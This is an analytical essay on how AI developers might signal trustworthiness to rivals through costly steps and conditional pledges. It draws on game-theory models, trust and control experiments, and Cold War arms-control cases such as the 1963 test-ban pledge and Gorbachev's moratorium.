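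They still cooperated much less than the model predicts. Their cooperation rate peaked at just over 40 per cent across all levels of initial trust, and at 54 per cent when initial trust was two thirds. When initial trust was one third, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time even at intermediate stakes, which counts against Kydd's claim that initial mistrust need not matter.

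Much of the failure seems to come from excessive pessimism. In conditions where trustworthy players should have cooperated in the first round, they defected 43.4 per cent of the time. In one such condition, defecting lowered the expected payoff from $0.91 to $0.65. The defectors also raised their trust less after seeing a cooperative move, and guessed the other player's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the cooperators.

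Officials and executives may reason better than students, but the students knew the payoffs and the odds and could see every move, advantages that real rivals lack. The 0.75 in the first example is what B should believe, and a real B's belief may well be lower. Americans in particular may find aggressive signals easier to believe than conciliatory ones. In the survey experiment *Quick on the Draw*, respondents saw mobilizing a small part of an army as credibly aggressive but did not see removing even a large part as conciliatory.

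### Kinds of cost

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can tie their hands, by making a public commitment that will lose them support at home if they don't follow through, or sink costs, by doing something costly at the outset, such as mobilizing troops. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. He acknowledged that real leaders do not always behave this way. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, offered a possible reason. Mobilizing troops sinks costs and also ties leaders' hands, because it improves the chance of winning a war, and leaders can gain by bluffing when one act does both.

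In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek extended the list to four by asking when the actor incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what happens later. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the four mechanisms to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the actor pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | CSET's AI examples |
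|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the actor pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models |
| Sunk | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Continuing verification, accounting for chips in data centres |
| Reducible | At once | Yes, the actor can offset the cost over time | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

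Quek's experiments suggest that a small cost often does not make a signal more credible. Sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs increased credibility only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when low. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* that experienced politicians respond to costs too. Both of Fearon's kinds of signal affected how members of the Israeli parliament judged a leader's resolve.

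Resolve, however, is willingness to carry out a threat, and a developer that wants to reassure its rivals has to show that it is trustworthy. Spending money shows that it badly wants their trust, but an exploiter wants that too. With the payoffs above, an exploitative actor would pay up to 3 to make its rival hold back and a trustworthy one only up to 2, so an exploiter would match any sum that a trustworthy actor was willing to burn. In Kydd's model, restraint is informative because only an exploitative actor gives up the gain from exploiting its rival, while both kinds of actor lose equally if a rival exploits them. A reassuring step should therefore reduce the developer's ability to exploit others, not just cost it money.

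This helps rank the steps open to a developer:

- **Publishing test results** costs little when the results are good, so a developer that publishes only then shows little about its intentions. Promising to publish before it runs the tests ties its hands, because everyone will notice if the results do not appear.
- **Admitting inspectors** imposes an instalment cost in staff time and in the risk of leaks. It costs more for a developer that is secretly racing, because inspectors might find out, and this difference makes it one of the more informative steps.
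- **Delaying a product** sacrifices sales that the developer may never recover. It reassures rivals about the race itself only if the developer also stops using the finished model to build the next one. Otherwise the delay may cost it revenue without costing it any of its lead.
- **Giving up revenue**, for instance by turning down a contract, is close to a pure sunk cost. A rich developer that expects to win the race can afford it whatever its intentions. If the money would have paid for more computing power, the sacrifice is more convincing.

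*Decoding Intentions* classifies the cost of Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as an instalment cost. Anthropic held the model back until another company had released a similarly capable product. This was a plausible sign that Anthropic did not want to start a rush to release, but weaker evidence that it would let a rival overtake it, because the delay ended once a rival had gone first.

### Steps a developer would take anyway

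Many safety measures also help the developer that adopts them. Business customers may insist on tested models, a reputation for caution may attract researchers, and a security programme that reassures competitors also keeps them from stealing the developer's work. An exploitative developer has the same reasons to adopt these measures. If it would take such a step 80 per cent of the time, the step raises trust only from 0.4 to 0.43 (the bottom row of the first table).

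The law can remove even that small effect. If a statute requires every developer to publish a safety plan and all of them comply, publication does not distinguish trustworthy developers from exploitative ones, and trust stays at 0.4. Rivals learn more from what a developer does beyond the legal minimum, unless it is only preparing for a rule it expects to come into force soon. Profitable or compulsory measures can still be useful. A safety test can find a dangerous flaw whatever the developer's motives, but rivals should not take the test as a sign that the developer would hold back when restraint became expensive.

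Outsiders often cannot tell which case applies. A company knows how much revenue it lost by delaying a product and whether the product was ready, but a rival sees only a later launch date. Suppose B thinks it equally likely that exploitative developers would take a given step 20 per cent of the time or 80 per cent. B should then use the average, 50 per cent, and its trust rises to 0.55. The step might be costly enough to justify trust of 0.75, but B cannot know that and keeps racing.

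CSET cautions that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments, or from firms in other industries and countries, and that officials may misread signals if they cannot judge the technology behind them. A developer can try to prove the cost of a step by disclosing its finances or unreleased models, but CSET notes that such transparency conflicts with privacy and security. Competing developers are better placed than a foreign ministry to judge the cost, because they pay similar bills for computing power and staff and can estimate from their own accounts what a month's delay costs.

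## When does a condition signal distrust?

A developer that says "We will stop if you do" avoids stopping alone, but competitors may take the condition as an accusation. *Styles of Announcing Conciliation* (Lindskold and Finch, 1981) compared conditional and unconditional wordings almost directly in a laboratory experiment. In it, 24 women and 24 men played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a simulated player, which cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and every time in the last ten. After round ten, one group received a handwritten note that amounted to "If you cooperate, I will". Another group's note promised cooperation outright and added that both players had to cooperate to earn the most points. The rest received no note.

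Subjects who received the outright promise cooperated more than those who received the conditional one, especially in the last ten rounds, when the simulated player was easiest to exploit. Those who received either promise cooperated more than those who received none.

The outright promise also gave a reason and appealed to what "we" could earn, which may explain some of its advantage. The simulated player never enforced its condition. In the last ten rounds it cooperated whatever the subject did, so someone who had read "If you cooperate, I will" could defect and lose nothing. The experiment therefore compared two ways of announcing the same generous behaviour, and does not show how people respond to a condition that the promisor acts on. The sample was also small.

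### The case against conditions

The argument that a condition signals distrust has three premises:

- A condition shows that its maker doubts the rival.
- A conditional promise costs nothing until the rival meets the condition.
- An exploitative actor would therefore make the same promise.

If all of this is true, the promise gives a rival no reason for trust and some reason for resentment.

A condition shows doubt, since an actor that was sure of its rival would not need one. But an actor with good intentions can still have doubts. In the earlier assurance game, a trustworthy actor that is only 60 per cent sure of its rival's restraint would race without a condition, so it has good reason to ask for one. Any harm must come from how the rival reacts to the doubt, which economists have studied in experiments on control.

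Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, paired a principal with an agent whose effort benefited the principal. The principal could set a minimum level of effort in advance. Most agents did less when the principal set a minimum, and most of those who did less said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

Later experiments found the same reaction but often a smaller loss. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the experiment with 476 subjects and largely confirmed the hidden costs, but these were usually too small to cancel the benefits of control. Kessler and Leider (2014), in *Procedural Fairness and the Cost of Control*, point out that one study that apparently failed to replicate the result found almost the same drop in average effort as the original (5.3 units against 5.5) but had only 30 agents in each group.

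Kessler and Leider suspected that people object more to how someone imposes control than to the control itself. In their experiment with 464 students, one player could give up to 120 units to a partner, who received double. When a minimum applied, the giver had to transfer at least 4 units. They varied who chose the minimum and who might have to obey it. Most pairs first agreed informally that the giver would transfer 40 units. The table shows the average transfers for those pairs.

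| How the minimum comes about | Partner does not want it | Partner wants it |
|---|---|---|
| One player imposes it on the other | 29.28 | 23.62 |
| One player imposes it on whichever of them becomes the giver | 27.27 | 24.95 |
| Both players must agree to it | 19.78 | 22.22 |

Partners who wanted to impose a minimum on the other player received less. When both had to agree to the minimum, partners who wanted one received slightly more, though the evidence for this is somewhat weaker and transfers in that version were low. Among pairs with no informal agreement, partners who wanted a minimum received more on average in every version. People seem to resent control mainly when it is one-sided and when they already had an informal agreement to honor.

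"We will stop if you do" most resembles the bottom row, because it puts the same limit on both sides and takes effect only if both accept it. A developer that demands inspections of a competitor's laboratories while keeping its own closed matches the top row. Competing developers also seldom have a friendly understanding that a condition could spoil. Kessler and Leider add that control left principals worse off only when the minimum was too low to get much from the least generous agents. By analogy, a developer gains least from a condition that offends its rivals without protecting it much.

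### What a binding contract hides

A binding agreement can also keep partners from learning whether they can trust each other. *Doing Away with Lawyers*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes a 2002 study in which Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan tested this. One player received $8 and could keep it or pass it to a partner, where it grew to $24. The partner could then split the money equally or keep $20 and return $4. Some players learned that their partner had chosen a binding contract and, after two rounds, that the partner had rejected it. Others played all four rounds without contracts.

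Every player with a contract passed the money on. Once their partner dropped the contract, only about 40 per cent did. Among players who never had one, about 86 per cent passed the money on at first, and there was no such decline in the third round. Malhotra and Murnighan concluded that people had credited the contract for their partner's good behaviour. This inference is rational, because compulsory honesty is no evidence of trustworthiness. But the partner's choice to drop the contract was also suspicious in itself, so the fall probably reflects both effects.

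Other research favours contracts. WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* describes a study of firms by Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger, who challenged the view that formal contracts drive out trust. In *After the deal*, Mislin, Campagna and Bottom had subjects negotiate an employment contract in the laboratory. Trust built through informal talk helped the parties carry out the deal, and so did an adequate contingent contract, one whose terms depend on later events. Developers could combine the two by starting with informal contact and then negotiating a conditional agreement.

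Like the experiments on GRIT, these results may not carry over to companies, partly because a company's board may be less easily offended than a student. Schilke, Powell and Schweitzer, in *A Review of Experimental Research on Organizational Trust*, examined 204 studies and found that most concerned one person's belief in another's goodwill. Where subjects could earn a bonus for their decisions, the median bonus was $6.

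### What a conditional promise costs

How much a developer gives up by making a conditional promise depends on how likely its rivals are to meet the condition. Suppose a developer expects to win the race, so it would lose 100 units on balance if everyone halted. If there is a 2 per cent chance that its rivals will meet the condition, its expected loss from the pledge is 2 units. If the good publicity is worth 5 units, the developer will sign a pledge that it hopes never to carry out.

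Rivals may be less likely to meet a condition than its wording suggests. If a condition requires five rivals to comply, and each does so with an independent probability of 0.7, the chance that all five comply is 0.7 to the fifth power, or 17 per cent. If any four of the five are enough, the chance rises to 53 per cent. Real companies watch each other, so one company's halt probably makes the next more likely. That would raise the chance that all five comply above 17 per cent, but never above 70 per cent, the chance that a given company complies.

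An unenforceable promise may still influence people. In the experiment reported in *Are non-binding contracts really not worth the paper?* (2006), players traded more under contracts that bound nobody than under contracts that bound some of them. The non-binding contracts guided behaviour particularly at the beginning. Lindskold and Finch's conditional note, which was also unenforceable, did better than no message.

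The last premise, that exploitative actors would sign too, is largely correct. Even an exploitative actor prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, so it gains if the condition is met. If it can cheat without being detected, it gains even more, because its rivals stop racing while it continues. A signature alone is therefore weak evidence of trustworthiness.

A conditional pledge can, however, expose a developer that would rather everyone kept racing. If halting would mean a loss of 100 and the publicity from signing is worth 5, such a developer signs when the chance of having to halt is 2 per cent, because its expected loss is only 2. At 17 per cent, the expected loss is 17 and it refuses. Refusing a pledge that rivals are likely to activate is therefore more informative about a developer's preferences than signing one that they will probably never activate.

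### Why a condition can help

An enforceable condition can produce restraint without revealing either side's motives. Suppose A and B each sign a binding promise to hold back if the other signs the same promise. If both sign, both hold back and get 4. If B refuses, A races and gets 2. Signing never leaves A holding back alone, which would give it 0, so A should sign however little it trusts B. To hold back first without conditions, A would have to think B was more likely than not to be trustworthy. An exploitative B would also sign, since 4 is better than 2, so A would not need to know which kind of rival it had.

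Much of this advantage disappears if B can break the promise. A must then be more than two thirds sure that B will keep it, the same threshold as in the game without promises. A penalty of 1 for racing after promising restraint lowers the threshold to one third. If each side sees a 40 per cent chance that the other will keep its promise, they can now cooperate, but at 20 per cent they still race. Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2026) give a similar reason why trust and contract enforcement can support each other. Where more than one outcome is stable, people's initial beliefs help decide which one they reach, so trust still matters when enforcement improves.

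An assurance contract extends the conditional promise to a group. It binds those who sign only once enough people have signed. Crowdfunding sites often work this way, charging backers only if their pledges reach the target. Such a contract would remove AI developers' fear of slowing down alone, provided the required number of signatories was large enough to include the rivals that mattered.

Conditions also match how many people behave. In public-goods experiments, where members of a group decide how much to pay into a common pool, some participants never contribute and some contribute regardless of what the others do. Many others are conditional cooperators, who contribute if the rest of the group does. A rival that takes every condition as a sign of bad faith will misjudge these people.

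*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models what happens when developers can make conditional promises and punish those who break them. Two teams race for a large prize. A team that takes safety precautions pays for them and moves more slowly, while one that skips them risks a disaster that would wipe out its gains. The teams belong to a simulated population whose members tend to copy whoever earns more.

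Suppose skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast. Without promises or penalties, teams learn to skip them whenever the chance of disaster is below about 78 per cent. But the teams as a group would be better off taking precautions whenever that chance is above about 33 per cent. Between these two figures, each team's interest conflicts with the group's.

Han and colleagues then let each pair of teams promise to take precautions. The promise holds only if both teams make it, and a team that breaks it loses speed. A team that refuses to promise can take risks without penalty. In the lower-risk part of the range where interests conflict, the most successful strategy is to take precautions only if the other team also promises to, and to punish a partner that cheats. At higher levels of risk, the teams that come to dominate take precautions whatever the other team does, without making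 the promise.

Voluntary promises did better in the model than blanket penalties for skipping precautions. When players could punish effectively at little loss to themselves, blanket penalties discouraged risk-taking even where it benefited the group. When punishment was weaker, blanket penalties left more unsafe work than voluntary promises did in much of the range where interests conflict. Voluntary promises also worked less well when punishment was weak, because some players promised safety and raced anyway. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

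These results favour conditional promises, but the comparison with blanket penalties uses a narrow measure of group benefit. In the model, a disaster destroys the gains of the team that took the risk and harms nobody outside the race, so skipping precautions can count as better for the group at a 30 per cent chance of disaster. If a disaster would also harm the public, the case for letting developers decline to promise without penalty is much weaker. The simulated players also learn by copying success over many races, which frontier developers may be unable to do if the first serious disaster ends the race.

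### Pledges for companies and for researchers

AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, has proposed conditional pledges for measures that would help if every frontier developer took them but would be burdensome and ineffective for one company alone. The company would promise to act once it was assured that all the others would too, and would explain how it could get that assurance. Anthropic made a conditional pledge in June 2026.

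The explanation is the most useful part of the proposal. Without it, a company could reject whatever evidence its competitors offered and never have to act. The requirement that all the others join is harder to defend, because it lets the most reluctant developer block everyone else. That requirement makes sense for a measure that a single holdout could ruin, but many measures would be worth taking if most of the leading companies joined.

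*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted online for comment, would apply the principle of an assurance contract to employees. Each signatory would promise to leave capabilities work for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every frontier developer signed. The provisional list of developers is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse all tasks except safety research.

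The organisers would first survey employees to find out whether they would accept any version of the pledge. They would then collect real names and keep them secret until enough people had signed. A website would show how many had signed at each company, without naming the company. These totals could be useful even if the walkout never happened, because they would show how many people were prepared to make a personal sacrifice. The employees who signed the July 2026 petition asked for an international framework, but they did not promise to stop work.

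Secrecy protects participants only until the walkout begins. After that they could lose their jobs, and those on US H-1B work visas would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. Employees in China might face consequences beyond dismissal. The organisers would also have to confirm where each person worked without alerting the employer, and the proposal's author knows of no risk-free way to do this.

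Getting enough signatures at every company may be harder still. If each of the seven had an independent 70 per cent chance of reaching *N*, the chance of all seven reaching it would be only 8 per cent. Leaving out the most reluctant companies would raise the chance but make the halt less useful. One commenter estimated that the developers he trusted least were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need xAI's employees to join. Signatories could use the running totals to prepare as the threshold came near, but the half-hearted could also use them to decide when to withdraw, since the proposal would let people revoke a pledge if their circumstances changed.

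### What makes a condition informative

Competitors can infer very little from a company's statement that it would slow down if the rest of the industry did. They could infer much more from this invented pledge: "If three of these four named competitors stop training models above a stated size by 1 March, and an agreed auditor confirms it, we will stop within a week for at least six months. The auditor starts work in our own data centres on Monday."

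The condition names specific companies, a size limit and a date, so the company making the commitment cannot later claim that nobody really slowed down, and its competitors know exactly what they would have to do to trigger the halt.

The trigger also has a real chance of being met. If each competitor has an independent 70 per cent chance of stopping, the chance that at least three of the four will stop is 65 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for all four. A developer that would lose 100 from a general halt therefore expects to lose 65 by signing, which is far more than good publicity is worth. If it signs and expects to have to keep its word, it probably prefers a general halt to a race.

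A developer that promises safety may not intend to keep its word, so competitors must be able to observe whether it complies. In the model by Han and colleagues, players who promised safety and raced anyway survived when punishment was weak, and competitors cannot punish a breach unless they detect it. An auditor would alert competitors to a breach so that they could resume training soon afterward, which would limit what the violator could gain.

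As a first step, a developer can admit the auditor on Monday without waiting for anyone else. Inspection hurts a developer that is secretly racing more than an honest one, so admitting the auditor is better evidence of honesty than signing an agreement. A developer with a comfortable lead could go further by pausing first and resuming if nobody followed. Its rivals would then know that it was willing to stop alone for at least the length of that pause.

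## What happened when states moved first?

Governments have sometimes restrained themselves before their rivals agreed to do the same. The table lists seven such moves by the United States, the Soviet Union and China.

| First move | Did it depend on rivals? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy halts nuclear tests in the atmosphere, 1963 | Yes, for the halt to continue | A test-ban treaty within two months |
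| China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, 1964 | No | No matching American promise |
| Nixon renounces biological weapons, 1969 | No | A treaty in 1972, which the Soviet Union secretly broke |
| Gorbachev halts all nuclear tests, 1985 | Not for the first five months | The United States kept testing |
| Gorbachev announces troop cuts, 1988 | No | A treaty on conventional forces in 1990 |
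| Bush withdraws short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | No | Similar Soviet measures about a week later |
| The United States ends destructive anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 | No | 36 other states joined by October 2023, without Russia or China |

### Two pauses in nuclear testing

In June 1963, President John F. Kennedy said at American University that the United States "does not propose to conduct nuclear tests in the atmosphere so ...", and promised not to be the first to resume. The United States moved first but conditionally, since its restraint began at once and a Soviet test would have ended it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Kennedy said the declaration was no substitute for a binding treaty but hoped it would help achieve one. The Columbus Dispatch, an Ohio newspaper, called the speech an "appeasement cue".

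The pledge was a modest military sacrifice, since the United States could still test underground. It was also easy to check, because a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that other countries can detect.

Negotiators in Moscow initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty 45 days after Kennedy's speech. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The next day, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev praised the speech to Averell Harriman, a senior American diplomat.

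The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called these events "the Kennedy experiment" and treated them as a real-world test of the ideas behind GRIT, the procedure of small announced steps. An essay from Harvard's Belfer Center lists other steps the two governments exchanged, including cuts in defence budgets, production of nuclear material for weapons, and troops in central Europe. Etzioni thought the exchange slowed because it had worked too well. The administration feared that public hopes were rising too fast, West Germany objected, and an election year was beginning. The Belfer Center essay argues that he missed further steps under President Lyndon Johnson, so the exchange may have lasted longer than he thought.

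But nobody can know whether the two sides would have signed the treaty without Kennedy's speech. Khrushchev had written to Kennedy in December 1962 that the time had come to end nuclear tests "once and for all", as American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013) recounts. The Cuban missile crisis had alarmed both governments that autumn, and Kennedy announced the Moscow talks in the same speech as his pledge. He may have hastened an agreement that both leaders already wanted. Critics also argued that the two sides could sign the treaty only because it still allowed underground testing, and that it ended up making such testing legitimate.

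In 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear explosions, including underground ones, from 6 August until 1 January 1986. The halt would last "even longer if the United States, on its part, refrains from conducting nuclear explosions". According to Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, he renewed the halt several times even though the United States carried out more than 20 tests in the meantime. He ended it only after an American test in February 1987.

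The Reagan administration had reasons to doubt Gorbachev. Khrushchev had started a similar test moratorium in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later, and many American officials were determined not to be fooled again. Some believed the Soviet Union had carried out unusually many tests just before it stopped. The United States was also continuing a nuclear build-up begun in 1981, while the Soviet one had slowed. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests", so a joint halt would prevent the United States from catching up.

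Other officials suspected that Gorbachev wanted to obstruct the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile shield. They had some grounds for this, since a Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit noted that limits on testing could constrain American work on directed-energy weapons.

The way Gorbachev announced the halt made matters worse. He told Reagan in a private letter on 28 July and announced it publicly the next day. Jack Matlock, later the American ambassador in Moscow, considered this typical Soviet procedure when Moscow expected no agreement. Washington also invited Soviet experts to measure a nuclear test in Nevada, and hurried to publicise the invitation just before Gorbachev's announcement. The Soviet news agency TASS dismissed the invitation as a distraction. Each government took the other's haste to claim credit as a sign of insincerity.

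The United States refused to stop nuclear testing partly for reasons that had little to do with trust. Reagan concluded in December 1985 that the country would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security. If he preferred to test whether or not the Soviet Union stopped, as a player in the prisoner's dilemma would, better evidence of Soviet sincerity could not have changed his decision.

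The halt may still have helped later. The two sides held six expert meetings on testing between July 1986 and July 1987, measured each other's explosions in a joint experiment in 1988, and in 1990 ratified two older treaties limiting tests. Collins, who interpreted Gorbachev's diplomacy as GRIT, argued that Gorbachev's persistence had begun to reduce Western suspicion. The political scientists Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman credited the initiative with improving the Soviet image among the American public, American allies and a few officials. But Gorbachev made many other concessions in those years, so it is hard to say how much the halt contributed.

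In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops within two years, without waiting for a Western response, and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. These cuts reduced what the Soviet Union could do in a war. Having fewer tanks near the border made a surprise attack harder, and Western satellites and observers could watch the tanks leave.

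NATO did not promise an equal cut in return. Talks on conventional forces began three months later, and in November 1990 members of both alliances signed a treaty limiting those forces. Economic trouble may explain the Soviet cuts better than diplomacy does, since Gorbachev also planned to cut weapons production by nearly 20 per cent. NATO benefited whatever his motive, because withdrawn divisions would have had to return before they could attack.

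### Giving up weapons of limited use

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon declared that the United States "will renounce the use of any form of deadly biological weapons". He limited future research to defence and ordered plans for disposing of existing stocks, without requiring rivals to do the same. The United States gave up little by this decision. Nixon's scientific advisers had found the weapons slow, unpredictable and of little use on the battlefield, and the country kept its nuclear and chemical arsenals.

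Nixon had other reasons to act. Five thousand scientists had signed a petition calling for a review of chemical and biological weapons policy, and foreign governments were criticising the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Officials also worried that many poorer countries could acquire biological weapons. Because the United States had a large nuclear arsenal, it stood to gain if no other country had a cheap alternative to nuclear weapons.

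The United States began destroying its biological weapons stocks and converting facilities in 1971. To make its restraint visible, it invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted site, and he accepted. The Soviet Union had wanted a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, but by August 1970 American diplomats saw signs that it might accept a separate ban on biological ones. The two governments published identical drafts a year later, and states signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention in 1972. Bidgood and Revill credit Nixon's move with adding momentum to the talks, although Britain had proposed the separate ban first, and the United States and the Soviet Union were both more interested in agreements on nuclear arms.

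The convention had no inspection system. After signing it, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. The head of a Russian research institute later said that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances, no matter what the United States did to prove them.

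Biological weapons had little military value, and the United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons, so it was protected from the worst effects of Soviet cheating. But their low value also made giving them up weak evidence of good intentions, since an exploitative state would have lost just as little by doing so.

President George H. W. Bush also gave up weapons that his armed forces could spare. On 27 September 1991 he announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove other short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. Bush invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps but said he would go ahead whatever it did.

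A failed coup in Moscow that August had made Washington worry about who controlled Soviet warheads. The measures also saved money while the federal deficit was $200 billion and growing. The US Navy was already interested in removing nuclear missiles from its surface ships, and the 1991 Gulf War had just shown how effective precise conventional weapons could be.

Gorbachev answered on 5 October with a similar list and added a one-year halt to nuclear testing. Bush announced a second round in January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, by then leading an independent Russia, responded the next day. Some Soviet officials had doubted that the American offer was genuine. The savings from Gorbachev's own measures, about 11 billion roubles by one Soviet estimate, may have helped to persuade them.

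On the day of the televised announcement, Bush had an American diplomat brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him. This was even less notice than Gorbachev had given Reagan in 1985, but Bush explained the plan himself to someone he knew well. Bidgood and Revill cannot tell whether the personal approach, the good relationship or the size of the cuts did most to make the offer believable. In *Finishing START and Achieving Unilateral Reductions*, Baglione (1997) considered two other explanations, the collapse of Soviet power and domestic politics. She concluded that neither was enough alone and emphasised the role of leaders.

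According to the Arms Control Association, supporters of unilateral measures value their flexibility because neither the US Senate nor the Russian parliament has to ratify them. But the informality of the 1991 measures also had drawbacks. Each country was to implement them informally and in parallel, as Rose Gottemoeller wrote in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2000), and the two sides had no common understanding of how to do so. Susan Koch, a former US arms-control official, reports that the US nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, but that the extent of Soviet and Russian implementation remains uncertain. In 2018 the US government accused Russia of rejecting or avoiding its obligations under the measures, in a passage quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2021). No treaty has limited the two countries' short-range nuclear weapons.

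The halt in nuclear testing lasted longer than other parts of the exchange. Gorbachev's new test halt, which Yeltsin extended, prompted members of both parties in Congress to introduce a bill suspending American nuclear tests. It became law in October 1992, and the United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since. The United States had not matched a similar Soviet halt six years earlier, when it was still developing a new generation of weapons.

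### Promises about future conduct

In April 2022 the United States committed "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". A direct-ascent weapon is a missile that flies from the Earth's surface to its target without going into orbit. Five months earlier, Russia had destroyed one of its own old satellites with such a missile, creating more than 1,500 trackable fragments, as Payload's *White House Bans US Direct-Ascent ASAT Weapons Testing* reports.

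The American pledge formalised a policy that had been implicit since 2008, according to SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022). The Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that the United States had not stated any intention to field a dedicated anti-satellite weapon since the Cold War, and that the pledge still allowed tests against simulated targets. The United States depends heavily on satellites, so it gains more than most countries from less orbital debris.

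If the United States broke its promise not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, the debris would be hard to hide. China's 2007 test produced over 3,500 trackable pieces, and more than 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. Other countries cannot check as easily whether the United States is developing these missiles without destructive tests.

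By October 2023, 37 states, including the United States, had committed not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests, according to Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023). But only the United States, Russia (including the Soviet Union), China and India had ever tested anti-satellite weapons against satellites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022), so most of the states that made the commitment had never conducted such a test. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 for a resolution encouraging states not to carry out these tests. Russia and China voted against it and India abstained, according to SpaceNews (2023).

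Russia and China want a binding treaty on weapons in space instead. Global Times' *China calls for preventing arms race and weaponization in outer space* reports that in October 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, argued that voluntary rules cannot keep weapons out of space and criticised "selective arms control". Fakti's *Missile race! Russia and Belarus reject weapons in space* describes a joint statement that month in which Russia and Belarus called for urgent negotiations on a treaty and endorsed a promise not to be the first to place weapons in space.

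Russia and China's draft treaty and the American pledge each leave out weapons that worry the other side. The United States and several allies oppose the treaty, objecting that it lacks effective verification and does not cover ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, according to News India Times' *At UNGA, India reaffirms support for a legally binding treaty* (2026). The American pledge does not cover weapons in orbit, which the US Air Force Secretary, Troy Meink, said in September 2026 that the United States already had, as Arab News' *Pakistan calls for legally binding treaty to prevent arms race* reports.

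China made a much broader promise after its first nuclear test in October 1964, when it declared that it would never, "at any time and under any circumstances", be the first to use nuclear weapons. It did not ask any other state to promise the same in return. China avoids accusing its rivals by setting no condition, but this gives them no evidence that it would keep its word in a war.

American planners cannot tell whether China will keep its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first until the pledge is tested, and by then a mistake could be catastrophic. The Soviet Union made a similar pledge in 1982, but Russia abandoned it in 1993. China's forces offer some indirect evidence. China long kept a small arsenal and stored most of its warheads separately from its missiles, which made a sudden first strike difficult. It has since built hundreds of new missile silos and enlarged its arsenal. These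 changes could help it retaliate, but they also give it more options for striking first.

The wording also doesn't settle some difficult cases. In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, the nuclear-policy scholar Tong Zhao asks whether the pledge forbids threats of first use and how it treats a demonstration explosion during a crisis. A similar American pledge might also encourage China to attack US allies with conventional weapons. Zhao thinks Washington should raise these questions with Beijing rather than dismiss the proposal.

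### Evidence beyond individual cases

*Three-Way Street*, by Goldstein and Freeman, looked for patterns across many exchanges among the United States, the Soviet Union and China between 1948 and 1989. Goldstein and Freeman used records of diplomatic events, scored by how cooperative or hostile each act was. They analysed these with vector autoregression, a statistical method that estimates how each series of scores depends on its own past and on the past of the others. They could see, for example, whether American behaviour changed after the Soviet Union became friendlier than its earlier behaviour predicted.

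The method helps separate three explanations set out in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (Goldstein and Freeman, 1991). A government following bureaucratic routine largely repeats what it did before, so a rival's first move has little effect. A government that reciprocates responds to what its rival has just done. A government with rational expectations acts on a forecast of its rival's behaviour, so it may respond before the rival moves or ignore a gesture it expected.

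The book found that the three powers did reciprocate and that reciprocity was effective. Relations improved in recent decades in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back". A follow-up, *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity* (1995), used the results to model American and Chinese cooperation. As its title suggests, a cooperative act does not necessarily bring an equal response.

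These findings support the general idea of moving first, but they are less useful for judging a particular pledge. Event records mix speeches and visits with major military decisions, and they leave out anything governments kept secret. A friendly reply may also have another cause, such as an economic crisis affecting both countries.

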